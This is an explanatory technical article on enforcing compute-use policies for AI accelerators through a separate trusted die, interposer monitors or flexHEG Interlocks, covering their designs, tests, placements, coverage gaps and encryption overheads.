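# Enforcing compute-use policies on AI accelerators with a separate trusted die: what it can and cannot guarantee

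## Accelerators, dies and the case for a trusted intermediary

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run neural networks. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading model can take more than 100,000 accelerators, and only a handful of firms can design or make them. This makes accelerators attractive to people looking for a place to apply rules about AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that a chip is a physical object that one party can have and another lack, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and send anywhere.

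Export controls already determine who may buy an accelerator. A compute-use policy governs what the owner may do with it after the sale, how much, how fast, with whose permission or until when. The policy has to be enforced in a building that the rule-setter may never enter.

One proposed way to enforce a compute-use policy is to add a second, smaller piece of silicon, made by or for someone the rule-setter relies on, which sits on the accelerator's connections and passes or blocks whatever crosses them. We call it a trusted die because the rule-setter relies on it, not because it has been proved safe. If the arrangement works, nobody has to trust the accelerator, its software or its owner.

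### The hardware and how data moves through it

A die is one piece of silicon, cut from a wafer that carries many copies of the same circuit. Manufacturers seal one or more dies in a package, a housing with electrical contacts, which is what most people call a "chip". NVIDIA describes its Rubin GPU as two compute dies in a single package, each about as large as chip-making equipment can print, with a total of 336 billion transistors. A chiplet is a die designed to share a package with other dies.

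An interposer is a silicon carrier that lies under dies placed side by side and connects them, much as a circuit board connects packaged chips. A passive interposer holds only wires. An active interposer also holds logic, so it can inspect a signal or stop it. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) proposes using an active interposer to guard untrusted chiplets. The paper compares the interposer to an ordinary chip with a large outline and rather simple, sparse logic, which a factory could make on an older process.

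High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the compute dies. In Rubin, each HBM stack has twelve memory dies. The stacks hold up to 288 gigabytes and exchange data with the compute dies at up to 22,000 gigabytes per second. Connections out of the package are slower. NVLink, which connects accelerators in the same rack, carries 3,600 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The direct link to the host processor, the general-purpose CPU that sends the accelerator data and instructions, carries 1,800 gigabytes per second. PCIe, the standard connection for attaching devices to a computer, carries 256 gigabytes per second and is the only route to the host in many other systems. According to NVIDIA's overview of the wider system, a rack holds 72 GPUs, all joined through NVLink switches. Traffic to other racks goes through a network card and Ethernet switches.

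Suppose a developer is training a language model across several such racks. The host processor fetches a batch of text, already converted to numbers, from storage and sends it to the accelerator with instructions. The accelerator holds a share of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in its HBM. Its compute dies read those weights, multiply them with the incoming data and write the results back to HBM. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so accelerators pass partial results to their neighbours over NVLink many times in a single step. They then work backwards through the model to compute gradients, which give the size and direction of the change each weight needs. Groups of accelerators that have processed different batches average their gradients. If the groups are in different racks, this traffic goes through the network cards. Every accelerator then updates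 its weights, and the next batch arrives. Now and then the host saves a copy of the weights to storage.

Most of the data never leaves the package. A component on the package's external connections can observe batches, instructions, partial results and gradients, but not the multiplications themselves.

### The parties

The owner buys and houses the accelerators, and may rent them out. The chip designer, such as NVIDIA, draws up the circuits but usually leaves manufacturing to a few other firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging that frontier accelerators use, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

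Companies as well as governments might set the rules. A chip designer might want to enforce its own terms of sale against customers who buy cheap gaming GPUs in bulk for AI training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that only a quorum of states can change. Who sets the rules affects whom the scheme has to guard against. A national regulator may be content to rely on its own country's chip designer, or on cloud companies that can see how their customers use the hardware. Rival states have a harder problem because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out, there may be no organisation that all of them would trust with such a detailed view of their AI programmes.

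### Two older ideas: the root of trust and the reference monitor

A software check is only as reliable as the layers beneath it. A login screen can't protect a system if the operating system under it is corrupt, and the operating system can't be trusted if the firmware that starts it is corrupt. The chain ends at a component that nothing beneath it checks. *Roots of Trust* (2016), a page from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this highly reliable component a root of trust, which other parts depend on for a critical security function. Many designers build it in hardware so that malicious software cannot alter it. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, its typical jobs are to check software before it starts, measure the system, store secret keys and report on the system's state.

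A chip that holds a secret key can digitally sign a report, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this chip produced the report and that nobody has changed it since. A root of trust can therefore authenticate reports about a remote machine, but it does not by itself stop the machine from doing anything.

The idea of a trusted intermediary that blocks forbidden operations descends from the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) described for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locks and encrypted lines could keep outsiders away, but they could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. Anderson proposed checking every reference a program makes to data, to another program or to a device against a list of what the program's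 user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

The checking mechanism must meet three requirements. It must always be invoked, with no privileged path around it. It must be tamperproof. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, which Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates with being capable of proof. A Honeywell computer of the day failed the first requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but this check lapsed whenever the supervisor program ran, even when the supervisor was acting for a user. Treating the supervisor as the checking mechanism would fail the third requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

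A modern accelerator is much harder to verify than that supervisor was, and its design is a trade secret. This is the main argument for a separate die. Instead of checking the accelerator, the rule-setter treats it as the malicious user and concentrates on a part simple enough to inspect. However, Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker finds it much harder to interfere with signals that stay inside the main chip, and that a part fitted afterwards may be easier to disconnect.

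Anderson's scheme also relied on measures outside the reference monitor for physical security. That was reasonable for the Air Force, which owned the computer, guarded the room and wanted the monitor to work. A compute-use policy cannot rely on such measures, because the machine is in a room that belongs to the party being restrained.

### Three kinds of policy

A usage log is a signed record of what an accelerator did, which someone other than its owner can check. For example, a rule might require accelerators to keep a signed count of the operations in each training run, and require the owner to show the regulator the record of any run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a run's size). US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set that threshold for reporting but relied on developers to count their own operations.

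A capability cap limits the total work, speed, memory or number of connected accelerators available to a job. For example, a cap might let an accelerator exchange data at full speed with the 71 others in its rack but only very slowly with anything outside. O'Gara and colleagues call this a fixed set, and contrast it with an adjustable cap, a limit on the number of connected chips that a regulator can raise or lower later. Export controls cap capability more crudely, by permanently restricting the performance of the whole chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that this does not help anyone who wants a chip to run frontier models at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

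Shutdown means the accelerator stops working. The rule could allow it to run only while it holds a valid licence, a signed permission that expires and that the owner must replace every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest the same interval for compulsory firmware updates in their flexHEG design, in which a small auditable processor blocks the accelerator if an update is overdue.

All three are common in proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found reports of compute use in five, limits on bandwidth or latency in five and kill-switches in four. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility, places on-chip metering and hardware off-switches at the research and development stage. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying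 workloads, making hardware tamper-resistant and enforcing usage restrictions as unsolved.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a trusted die needs the following to be true.

1. Mediation: everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes the trusted die.
2. Recognition: the die can recognise a breach of the rule from what passes.
3. Dependence: the accelerator cannot do useful work if the die refuses to pass its traffic.
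4. Honest manufacture: the manufacturer built the die as claimed.
5. Resistance to the owner: the owner cannot remove or alter the die, or cannot do so unnoticed.
6. No unmediated channel: nothing useful travels by another physical route, such as variations in power draw, heat or radio emissions.

If all six hold, the owner either cannot use that accelerator to break the rule or cannot do so undetected. This applies only to accelerators that carry the die. Koopmanschap and Barten treat hidden hardware as a separate, large problem. They report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company.

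Which traffic the trusted die mediates depends on where the designer draws the accelerator's boundary. Petrie and colleagues put the memory inside the protected enclosure, so traffic between the compute dies and HBM does not pass through their processor. Nabeel and colleagues put their monitors between the processors and the memory, so every read and write must pass through them. On Rubin's figures, mediating memory traffic as well would add 22,000 gigabytes per second to what the die must handle.

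Anderson's requirements correspond to items in the list. "Always invoked" is mediation, "tamperproof" is resistance to the owner, and "small enough to check" gives anyone a chance of confirming honest manufacture. Recognition was easy in 1972 because the system could look up in a table whether a user may read a file, but there is no such table for deciding which streams of numbers belong to a forbidden training run. Dependence was also easy, because the user's program ran on the same machine that did the checking.

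The three kinds of policy lean on the premises unequally.

| Premise | Usage log | Capability cap | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | All traffic, or the log has gaps | All traffic that counts towards the cap | Some traffic the accelerator cannot do without |
| Recognition | Strong: the die must measure the work | Depends on what the cap limits | Weak: the die checks a licence |
| Dependence | Weak | Strong | Strong |
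| Honest manufacture | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Resistance to the owner | Visible tampering is enough | Tampering must disable the accelerator | Tampering must disable the accelerator |
| No unmediated channel | No route for unlogged work | No route fast enough to get round the cap | No route able to keep the accelerator useful |

A log only has to be complete and genuine, because people impose the penalty for a breach later. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Such an enclosure deters a covert adversary, who breaks the rule only when expecting not to be caught. It does not stop an overt adversary, who does not mind being caught and can open the enclosure and carry on computing. A promise about future use has to hold against overt adversaries too, so for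 such promises Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that detects tampering and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets past the guard.

Caps differ most in what the die must recognize to enforce them. To limit how many accelerators work together, the die must identify the devices at the other end of a connection, which it can do using cryptographic identities. Limiting the total work in one training run requires the die to determine which operations belong to the same run, perhaps across thousands of accelerators and several months.

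Whatever the policy, both the rule-setter and the owner need the die to be manufactured honestly. The rule-setter fears that it will let too much through, while the owner fears a hidden function that could spy on the work or switch off the accelerator without authority. Petrie and Aarne make the absence of such backdoors a separate design requirement. The owner's fear is greatest with shutdown policies, because the die's whole purpose is then to be able to stop the accelerator.

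To enforce a shutdown, the die needs a reliable clock and the ability to check a signature. It doesn't need to understand the computation or sit on every connection. But it must withhold something the accelerator cannot get elsewhere, and an accelerator with a model already loaded in its memory may need little more than instructions and a way to send out results.

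## The original interposer designs and what they were tested against

In the 2019 design by Nabeel and colleagues, an untrusted chip can reach memory only through the trusted interposer. The design is for building a computer from chiplets sold on the open market without having to trust the companies that made them. Any of those chiplets might contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture, and Trojans are hard to find by inspection. Security features on the same chip don't help much, because whoever planted the Trojan could have disabled them too.

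*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the work, proposes making only part of the computer in a trusted factory, because cost typically prevents such factories from offering the newest manufacturing processes. Advanced but untrusted factories make the processors and memories, a trusted factory makes an active interposer on an older process, and a trusted facility assembles the package.

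### How ISEA handles a memory request

The 2019 design is called ISEA (interposer-based security-enhanced architecture). Processor and memory chiplets sit side by side on the interposer, which contains the bus, the shared wiring and switching logic through which processors reach memory. A transaction monitor sits between the bus and each memory chiplet. No processor has a direct connection to any of these memories, so every read and write must cross the bus and then pass a monitor.

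Each monitor keeps its rules in its own registers. An address rule has four parts: the identity of a processor, a 32-bit address, a 32-bit mask and a permission (read only, write only or both). The mask turns the address into a range by marking which of its bits may vary. Setting all those bits to zero gives the start of the range, and setting them all to one gives the end. The circuit can compute both with a few logic gates.

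In the example that Nabeel and colleagues simulate, processor 0x1 may use the 32,768 bytes at addresses 0x2000_0000 to 0x2000_7FFF. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, whose digits run from 0 to F.) Suppose the processor requests address 0x2000_F800, which is outside this range.

1. The processor's request enters the interposer through a bus interface, which attaches the identity 0x1 to it.
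2. The bus works out which memory chiplet holds the address and routes the request there.
3. The monitor in front of that memory compares the identity, address and type of access with its rules. The address lies 63,488 bytes past the start of the range, nearly twice as far as the rule permits, and no other rule covers it.
4. The monitor drops the request, so it never reaches the memory, and sends an error response to the processor.

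The monitor blocks anything that no rule allows, so 0x2000_F800 needed no rule forbidding it. If the rule-writer forgets something, the likely result is a program that fails rather than a leak.

A data rule checks the value a processor is trying to write as well as the address. It has five parts: a processor's identity, an address, an address mask, a forbidden value and a value mask. It can stop a secret key from ending up in shared memory, for example, or stop a processor from overwriting particular data in a place where it may otherwise write. On this bus the value arrives one clock cycle after the address, so the monitor has to hold the write for a cycle while it checks. Because the rule checks for a pattern of bits, it would not match the same secret in another form.

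The rules are effective only if untrusted parties cannot change them. In ISEA, only a trusted configuration unit can write to the registers, through an interface that the chiplets cannot reach. This unit also loads the initial data, schedules the work and starts the computation. It can be an outside machine or a trusted processor on top of the interposer.

Nabeel and colleagues put the monitors next to the memories rather than next to the processors to save hardware. The bus has already partly decoded the address by the time it reaches a memory, and each monitor needs to store only the rules for its own memory.

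Recognition is as easy here as it was for Anderson, since the monitor only has to look up a permission.

### Attacks that the wiring rules out

A malicious chiplet might also interfere with traffic between other chiplets. Nabeel and colleagues consider four ways it could do this and argue that the system's layout prevents all of them "by construction", before any monitor applies a rule.

- *Snooping* means reading data meant for another chiplet. Each chiplet connects to the bus through an interface in the interposer, and this interface passes on only what the chiplet sent or what is addressed to it.
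- *Spoofing* means posing as another chiplet. The interposer's interface assigns the identity, so a chiplet has no way to put a false one on a request.
- *Modification* means changing data on its way between two other chiplets. That data travels over wires and logic in the interposer, which a third chiplet can't touch.
- *Rerouting* means diverting such data to an unauthorised chiplet. The same separation prevents it, because the routing logic is in the interposer too.

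This argument is strong in that it doesn't require recognising an attack or knowing anything about the chiplets' designs, but it assumes that the factory built the interposer as drawn and that the chiplets have no other connection to each other. Of the six premises, ISEA's wiring provides mediation and dependence, as long as the interposer is manufactured honestly.

The designers could have used a passive interposer instead of an active one and routed all traffic through a separate security chiplet, which would be closer to the usual idea of a trusted die. The 2020 version rejects this option because the security chiplet would become a bottleneck and the buyer would need trusted manufacturing for both the interposer and the chiplet.

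### The 2019 tests

Nabeel and colleagues designed a system with 64 ARM Cortex-M0 cores, small processors of the kind found in microcontrollers. Four processor chiplets held 16 cores each, and four memory chiplets held one megabyte each. The researchers simulated the circuits and produced a detailed physical layout but did not manufacture a chip.

Simulations tested the monitors against four attacks. The first was the request for address 0x2000_F800. In the second, a processor tried to write a secret key (represented by the value 0x0BAD_BEEF) to shared memory. In the third, two processors were supposed to check each other's work by running the same computation, but one tried to access the other's stored result, which would have let it hide its own false answer. In the fourth, a processor tried to clear a semaphore, a marker showing that another processor has claimed a shared resource. The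 monitors blocked all four, using address rules for the first and third and data rules for the second and fourth.

In simulation, the circuit follows its rules. But the same people chose the attacks and wrote the rules that stop them, so the result is weak evidence about attacks they did not think of. None of the four attacks targeted the configuration unit, which could have switched the protection off.

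With the interposer built on a 65-nanometre process, adding the security features raised power by 14%, from 347 to 396 milliwatts. Delay, the time a signal needs to travel the slowest path between two clock ticks, rose by 20%, from 10.5 to 12.6 nanoseconds. This would lower the maximum clock speed from about 95 to 79 megahertz. The area of the interposer's logic more than doubled, but this needed no extra silicon because the interposer has to be large enough to carry the chiplets anyway and most of it is empty.

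A trusted factory would probably use an older process, so the researchers also tried a 90-nanometre interposer. Power was 450 milliwatts and delay was 17.2 nanoseconds. The researchers had no 90-nanometre version without security for comparison, so these figures combine the power and delay added by the monitors with those added by the older technology.

### What the 2020 version added

The journal version adds man-in-the-middle attacks, in which a chiplet hijacks the communication between two others, as a fifth type of attack that the wiring rules out. It also puts a trusted Cortex-M0 core, PROC-0, inside the interposer. PROC-0 schedules the work, divides up the shared memory, and writes and updates the rules. An external configuration unit still loads programs and collects results. PROC-0 does not handle individual memory requests, so it shouldn't slow them down.

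An attacker now learns less from a refusal, because the monitor takes the same time to allow or deny a request and returns the same error whether the address is protected or unused. PROC-0 now receives an alert about each blocked request, and its software could cut off a processor that keeps making them. These alerts are the closest thing in the design to a usage log, but they would record only refusals, not the work the processors were allowed to do.

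Nabeel and colleagues also propose guarding against memory chiplets that corrupt their contents. The monitor would compute a short check code for each write, store it in a separate trusted memory and check the data against it when a processor reads them back. One such code would need 50% more memory. They could not include this check in the prototype because their 90-nanometre component library had no memory blocks. The check would not catch a processor that computes a wrong answer and then writes it correctly. To catch that error, they suggest running the same computation on several processors and taking a majority vote.

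In the main new test, the cores split up a fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. PROC-0 placed the input in memory, started the cores and gathered the results. Address rules kept each core out of the others' memory regions. When core 0x2 tried to write to 0x4002_0070, where core 0x1 stored its result, the monitor blocked the write and the stored value did not change. The researchers also repeated the key and semaphore attacks, again in simulation. They left the full system-management software to future work.

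The 2020 measurements are more useful than the earlier ones because they compare secure and non-secure systems that both have a 90-nanometre interposer. Nabeel and colleagues also laid out the whole system as one ordinary 65-nanometre chip.

| Design | Power without and with security (mW) | Delay without and with security (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, 65 nm interposer | 347 → 396 | 10.5 → 12.6 |
| 2020, 90 nm interposer | 266.4 → 300.9 | 9.72 → 9.83 |
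| 2020, single 65 nm chip | 239.5 → 272.7 | 9.79 → 9.29 |

Power again rose by 13 or 14%, but the large delay penalty disappeared. The single chip even became faster, because the designers had split its long signal paths into shorter steps. This split allows a faster clock but makes some operations take more clock cycles, so none of these delay figures measures how much a program would slow down.

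Each monitor in the standard version held up to 16 address rules and 16 data rules. The researchers also tried 32, 64 and 128 of each, and most of the overheads roughly doubled with each step, though delay grew more slowly. Spreading the 64 cores over eight chiplets instead of four made the interposer 47% larger and shortened the delay by 10%.

If each of the prototype's four monitors passes one 32-bit word per clock tick, together they can check about 1.6 gigabytes per second. Rubin's memory traffic can be more than 10,000 times as fast. Designers could build wider and faster monitors for an AI accelerator, but a prototype this small gives little idea of what they would cost.

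### Larger systems and a gap in the rules

*Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to 64 larger cores. It replaced the bus with a network of routers in the interposer and put the security checks where chiplets connect to the network. The secure design used 18.5% less silicon and 3.2% less power than a non-secure design with a passive interposer. The silicon saving came from moving the network and the voltage regulators from separate chiplets into the interposer, so the comparison does not isolate the overhead of the security checks.

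The network also did not carry all the traffic, because each processor chiplet had a direct link to a cache chiplet, a small, fast memory for frequently used data. Only requests that went on to external memory met a security check. That was acceptable for protecting the external memory, but someone who wanted to know how much work the processors did would have missed most of the traffic.

Park and colleagues also describe an active interposer manufactured by the French laboratory CEA-LETI with STMicroelectronics. The 65-nanometre interposer carried 96 cores in six chiplets and had network links, voltage regulators and sensors, but Park and colleagues mention no security monitors in it. Active interposers are therefore proven technology, but the evidence for the security design comes from simulation and layout.

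Three of ISEA's designers later helped find a flaw in it. Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, call the 2020 architecture "overly simplistic" and show that it would miss a leak between chiplets. The leak arises from cache coherence, the mechanism that keeps several processors' copies of the same data consistent. The messages involved would cross the trusted interposer, but they break no access rule, so a monitor that checks only permissions would not flag them.

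*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a review by some of the same researchers, calls this inability to inspect coherence messages "a critical limitation". Newer checkers that do inspect them address it, and slowed a 64-core system by about 4% on average in tests. Programs that move a lot of data between caches and memory slow down more. The review still lists secure boot (checking software before it starts) and support for UCIe, an emerging standard for connecting chiplets, as future work.

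### The earlier idea of stacking a monitor on the processor

Nearly a decade before ISEA, *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration* (Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues, 2010) proposed putting the security circuits on a second die, called the control plane. This die would sit directly on an ordinary commercial processor and connect to it through short vertical wires. Most customers would buy the processor alone, and only the few who needed extra security would pay for the second die.

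The control plane could copy, divert, replace or cut off signals through the vertical wires. This would require the manufacturer to build special connection points into every processor, including those sold without the second layer. As a demonstration, Valamehr and colleagues designed a monitor that stops one program from learning another's secrets through their shared cache. The cache's maximum clock speed stayed at about 151 megahertz when the monitor was added. Reserving part of the cache for the protected program slowed other programs by 0.2% on average.

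In a 2013 follow-up, *A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development*, Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues assigned the control plane to a trusted factory and the processor to an untrusted one. They estimated that 128 connection points would add about 4.5% to the area of a very simple processor, and proportionally less to a modern one. They also tried two small versions on reprogrammable chips, one that restricted which instructions a program could run and one that encrypted memory.

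A stacked monitor can observe individual instructions inside the processor, whereas ISEA, an interposer, observes only what a chiplet sends out. This extra visibility would make it much easier to recognize computations covered by a compute-use policy. But the monitor's connection points are part of the untrusted chip. Nabeel and colleagues object that if the chip's maker has tampered with these points, they may fail or send the monitor false data.

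Valamehr and colleagues' threat model covers accidental design flaws and malicious software but not hardware Trojans. They did not believe it was yet possible to add a trustworthy layer to a processor "riddled with malicious inclusions" and expect the combination to be highly trustworthy. ISEA does not rely on the untrusted chip's cooperation, but it cannot observe what happens inside the chip.

### Who the adversary was

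ISEA's adversary is a malicious chiplet, or a malicious program running on one, that attacks the rest of the system through the interposer. Nabeel and colleagues exclude side channels, attacks that take place entirely within a chiplet, and physical attacks by the machine's users. They hope eventually to put power sensors in the interposer to catch some of the stealthier activity.

The original interposer designs depend on trusting the interposer's designer and manufacturer, the facility that assembles the package, the configuration unit and the place where the machine runs. In *Securing Heterogeneous 2.5D ICs Against IP Theft through Dynamic Interposer Obfuscation*, Talukdar, Chaudhuri and colleagues call the assumption of a secure runtime environment a "key shortcoming". They are concerned about a user who takes the package apart to steal its design.

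The assumption makes sense for the customers Nabeel and colleagues had in mind, such as US government agencies that build small numbers of specialised machines and can guard them. Like the owner of Anderson's Air Force computer, these customers want the protection to work. The 2020 version lets the "trusted end-user" decide how the software should respond to blocked requests. Under a compute-use policy, that user would have a reason to defeat the monitor.

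None of these researchers set out to police AI accelerators. According to a short passage on hardware accelerators in general in the 2020 version, ISEA could monitor an accelerator that uses shared memory outside its own chiplet. An accelerator with its own integrated memory could work there undetected. ISEA's rules govern access to data. Neither its four-part address rules nor its five-part data rules include a running total, a speed limit or an expiry date, so a processor that stays within its permitted addresses can run any computation for any length of time.

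## Where a mediating component could sit in an AI accelerator

FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") is a proposal specifically for AI accelerators, and it assumes the owner may want to bypass it. Petrie and Aarne set out the technical options in 2025 for ARIA, a British government research agency. In their basic design, a small auditable Guarantee Processor checks the accelerator's activity against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. For stronger guarantees, they add an Interlock on the accelerator's main data path, through which all incoming data and instructions would have to pass.

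This would give the rule-setter mediation, the first of the six premises. The rule-setter could then treat the accelerator as a black box and need much less information from its designer. But a real accelerator has several connections that carry very different amounts of data, so the Interlock's placement matters a great deal.

Suppose accelerator A has computed gradients that accelerator B needs. With the fullest version of the Interlock, the transfer would go roughly like this:

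1. A sends the gradients, which arrive in a buffer (a small holding memory) in A's Interlock.
2. The Guarantee Processor reads some or all of the buffer and checks whether the rules allow the transfer.
3. If they do, the Interlock encrypts the gradients with a key that only approved recipients hold. It adds a code that will reveal any change made on the way.
4. B's Interlock checks the code, decrypts the gradients and passes them to B.

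The encryption is necessary because the cable between A and B is outside the enclosures, where the owner can reach it. Controlling the keys also gives the Guarantee Processors a record of which accelerators are working together. A simpler Interlock would leave out the encryption and only let the Guarantee Processor read the buffer.

Some flexHEG designs have no Interlock. The Guarantee Processor could instead plug into a spare PCIe slot and read the accelerator's memory, or it could replace the module that manages the server. Both options are fairly easy to install, but neither puts the processor on the main data path. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify what the processor reads, because the data passes through several other components first. These designs also don't provide mediation, because a device that only observes traffic can't block it.

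### The published placements

Petrie and Aarne suggest four places for an Interlock: on the accelerator die, on a chiplet near it, in the HBM, or in a separate component that relays network traffic. The table splits the last option into network cards and switches because they carry different traffic.

| Placement | Traffic it can inspect | Traffic it misses | Who must cooperate | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
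| Block on the accelerator die | Potentially all of it, including internal signals | Anything the designer does not route to it | Accelerator designer | No |
| Neighbouring chiplet | Any connection that the designer runs through it | Work inside the accelerator die | Accelerator designer and packaging firm | No |
| Part of an HBM stack | Reads from and writes to that stack | Other stacks, data that never reaches HBM, work inside the die | Memory maker and accelerator designer | No |
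| Network card | Traffic to other racks | Traffic within the rack, and everything inside the package | Data-centre operator, and perhaps the card's maker | Yes |
| Switch within the rack | Traffic between accelerators in the rack | Traffic with the host, and everything inside the package | Switch maker and data-centre operator | Possibly |

Putting the mediating component on the accelerator die has a supply-chain advantage, because both are made in the same factory run and nobody can divert accelerators before the component is attached. NVIDIA reportedly already has 10 to 40 small management cores on each of its GPUs, some of which can access the memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider turning existing cores into a Guarantee Processor through a firmware update, which could also be applied to accelerators already in use.

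However, if the component were a block on the accelerator die instead of a separate trusted die, the rule-setter would have to rely on the accelerator's manufacturer, and an auditor would have to check one small part of a chip whose overall design is secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of that part alone.

Another on-die proposal could stop the accelerator without inspecting any of its traffic, so it involves no mediation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of independent security blocks across the accelerator. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors and controls a piece of logic that the accelerator needs. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100.

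The neighbouring chiplet is the closest match to the trusted die that the six premises describe. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) preferred a separate chip because they expected it to be easier to audit than a block inside a closed design, less disruptive for the accelerator's designer and reusable with other accelerators. Its main weakness is that someone who intercepts accelerators before assembly gets unrestricted ones. The designer could prevent this by cryptographically pairing each accelerator with one secure processor, without which the accelerator won't run. But the rule-setter would then have to trust a lock inside the accelerator, and the separate die was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

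There is also little room for a chiplet, because the compute dies and HBM have to be close together for data to move between them quickly.

An Interlock could sit in the HBM, which every leading accelerator needs and few firms can make. It could take snapshots of the accelerator's memory and recompute a random sample of results to check them. Today's HBM has little or no programmable logic, though Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some. Since each stack holds only part of the data, monitors in different stacks would have to combine their observations.

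Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a third party to add a mediating component without relying on the accelerator designer. Operators already replace these cards. Amazon fits its own in its NVL72 systems (racks of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs) and uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Petrie and colleagues expect that early flexHEG systems might use a custom card as the Guarantee Processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. The large cloud companies would still have to give up or adapt their own network hardware and protocols, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

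A mediating component in the network card would miss a lot of traffic. The card serves the backend network, which connects the racks. A separate frontend network connects to the internet and to stored data, and a third network is for monitoring the equipment. Even if every backend card contained an Interlock, the owner could still run a job over NVLink inside one rack without sending anything through the cards.

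That job could be quite large. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has up to 20,736 gigabytes of HBM. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. One rack could hold the model many times over, and the owner could run or fine-tune it there. But Meta used 16,000 H100s to train the model from scratch, and a job on that scale has to send a lot of traffic between racks.

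Interlocks in the NVLink switches would cover the traffic inside the rack, but they would have to be extremely fast. A Rubin rack can exchange about 259,000 gigabytes per second over NVLink, or 3,600 for each GPU. Some switches also combine data from several accelerators, which they can't do while the data is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne would make those switches part of the flexHEG system, so that they could decrypt the data, combine it and encrypt the result.

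A third party working alone can therefore install an Interlock only in places that leave large gaps. Closing those gaps requires an Interlock on every external connection, which in practice can't be done without the accelerator designer's help.

The Interlock's task is easier if the boundary surrounds several accelerators instead of one. If a secure enclosure holds a whole rack, all the NVLink traffic stays inside it, and the Interlock has to handle only what enters or leaves the rack. But the rule-setter can then no longer tell from the Interlock which accelerator in the rack did what.

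### Why mediation costs more near the compute

Petrie and Aarne use the H100 as an example. It exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with other accelerators over NVLink and 128 with the host over PCIe. An Interlock between the compute die and the memory would therefore have to handle about 23 times as much traffic as one on the host connection. It would also have to add less delay, since accelerators access their memory much more often than they use the network.

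The gap between memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth is growing. From the H100 to Rubin, PCIe bandwidth doubled and NVLink bandwidth quadrupled, while memory bandwidth rose more than sevenfold. A device that only takes measurements might still work after such a change, but an Interlock has to match the speed of the connection it sits on.

To see what encryption would cost, Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing it would take. The standard cipher AES-256 processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations per byte, which they round to 50 operations. Authentication, the code that reveals tampering, adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit integers. The share of its computing power that encryption would need is therefore:

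share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host connection (PCIe) | 128 | 9.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | about 0.5% |
| Other accelerators (NVLink) | 900 | 6.75 × 10<sup>13</sup> | about 3% |
| Memory (HBM) | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | about 11% |

(Petrie and Aarne's calculation for PCIe has a misprint. It shows the memory figure of 3,000 gigabytes per second, but their answer of 0.5% follows from 128.)

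These are order-of-magnitude figures. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues also estimated 3% for NVLink, but they assumed 60 operations per byte and left out authentication. Dedicated circuits might be more efficient than the estimate suggests, and the H100 already has such circuits for PCIe traffic. Dedicated circuits can also keep the delay small by preparing most of the encryption before the data arrives, although those in the H100 do add some.

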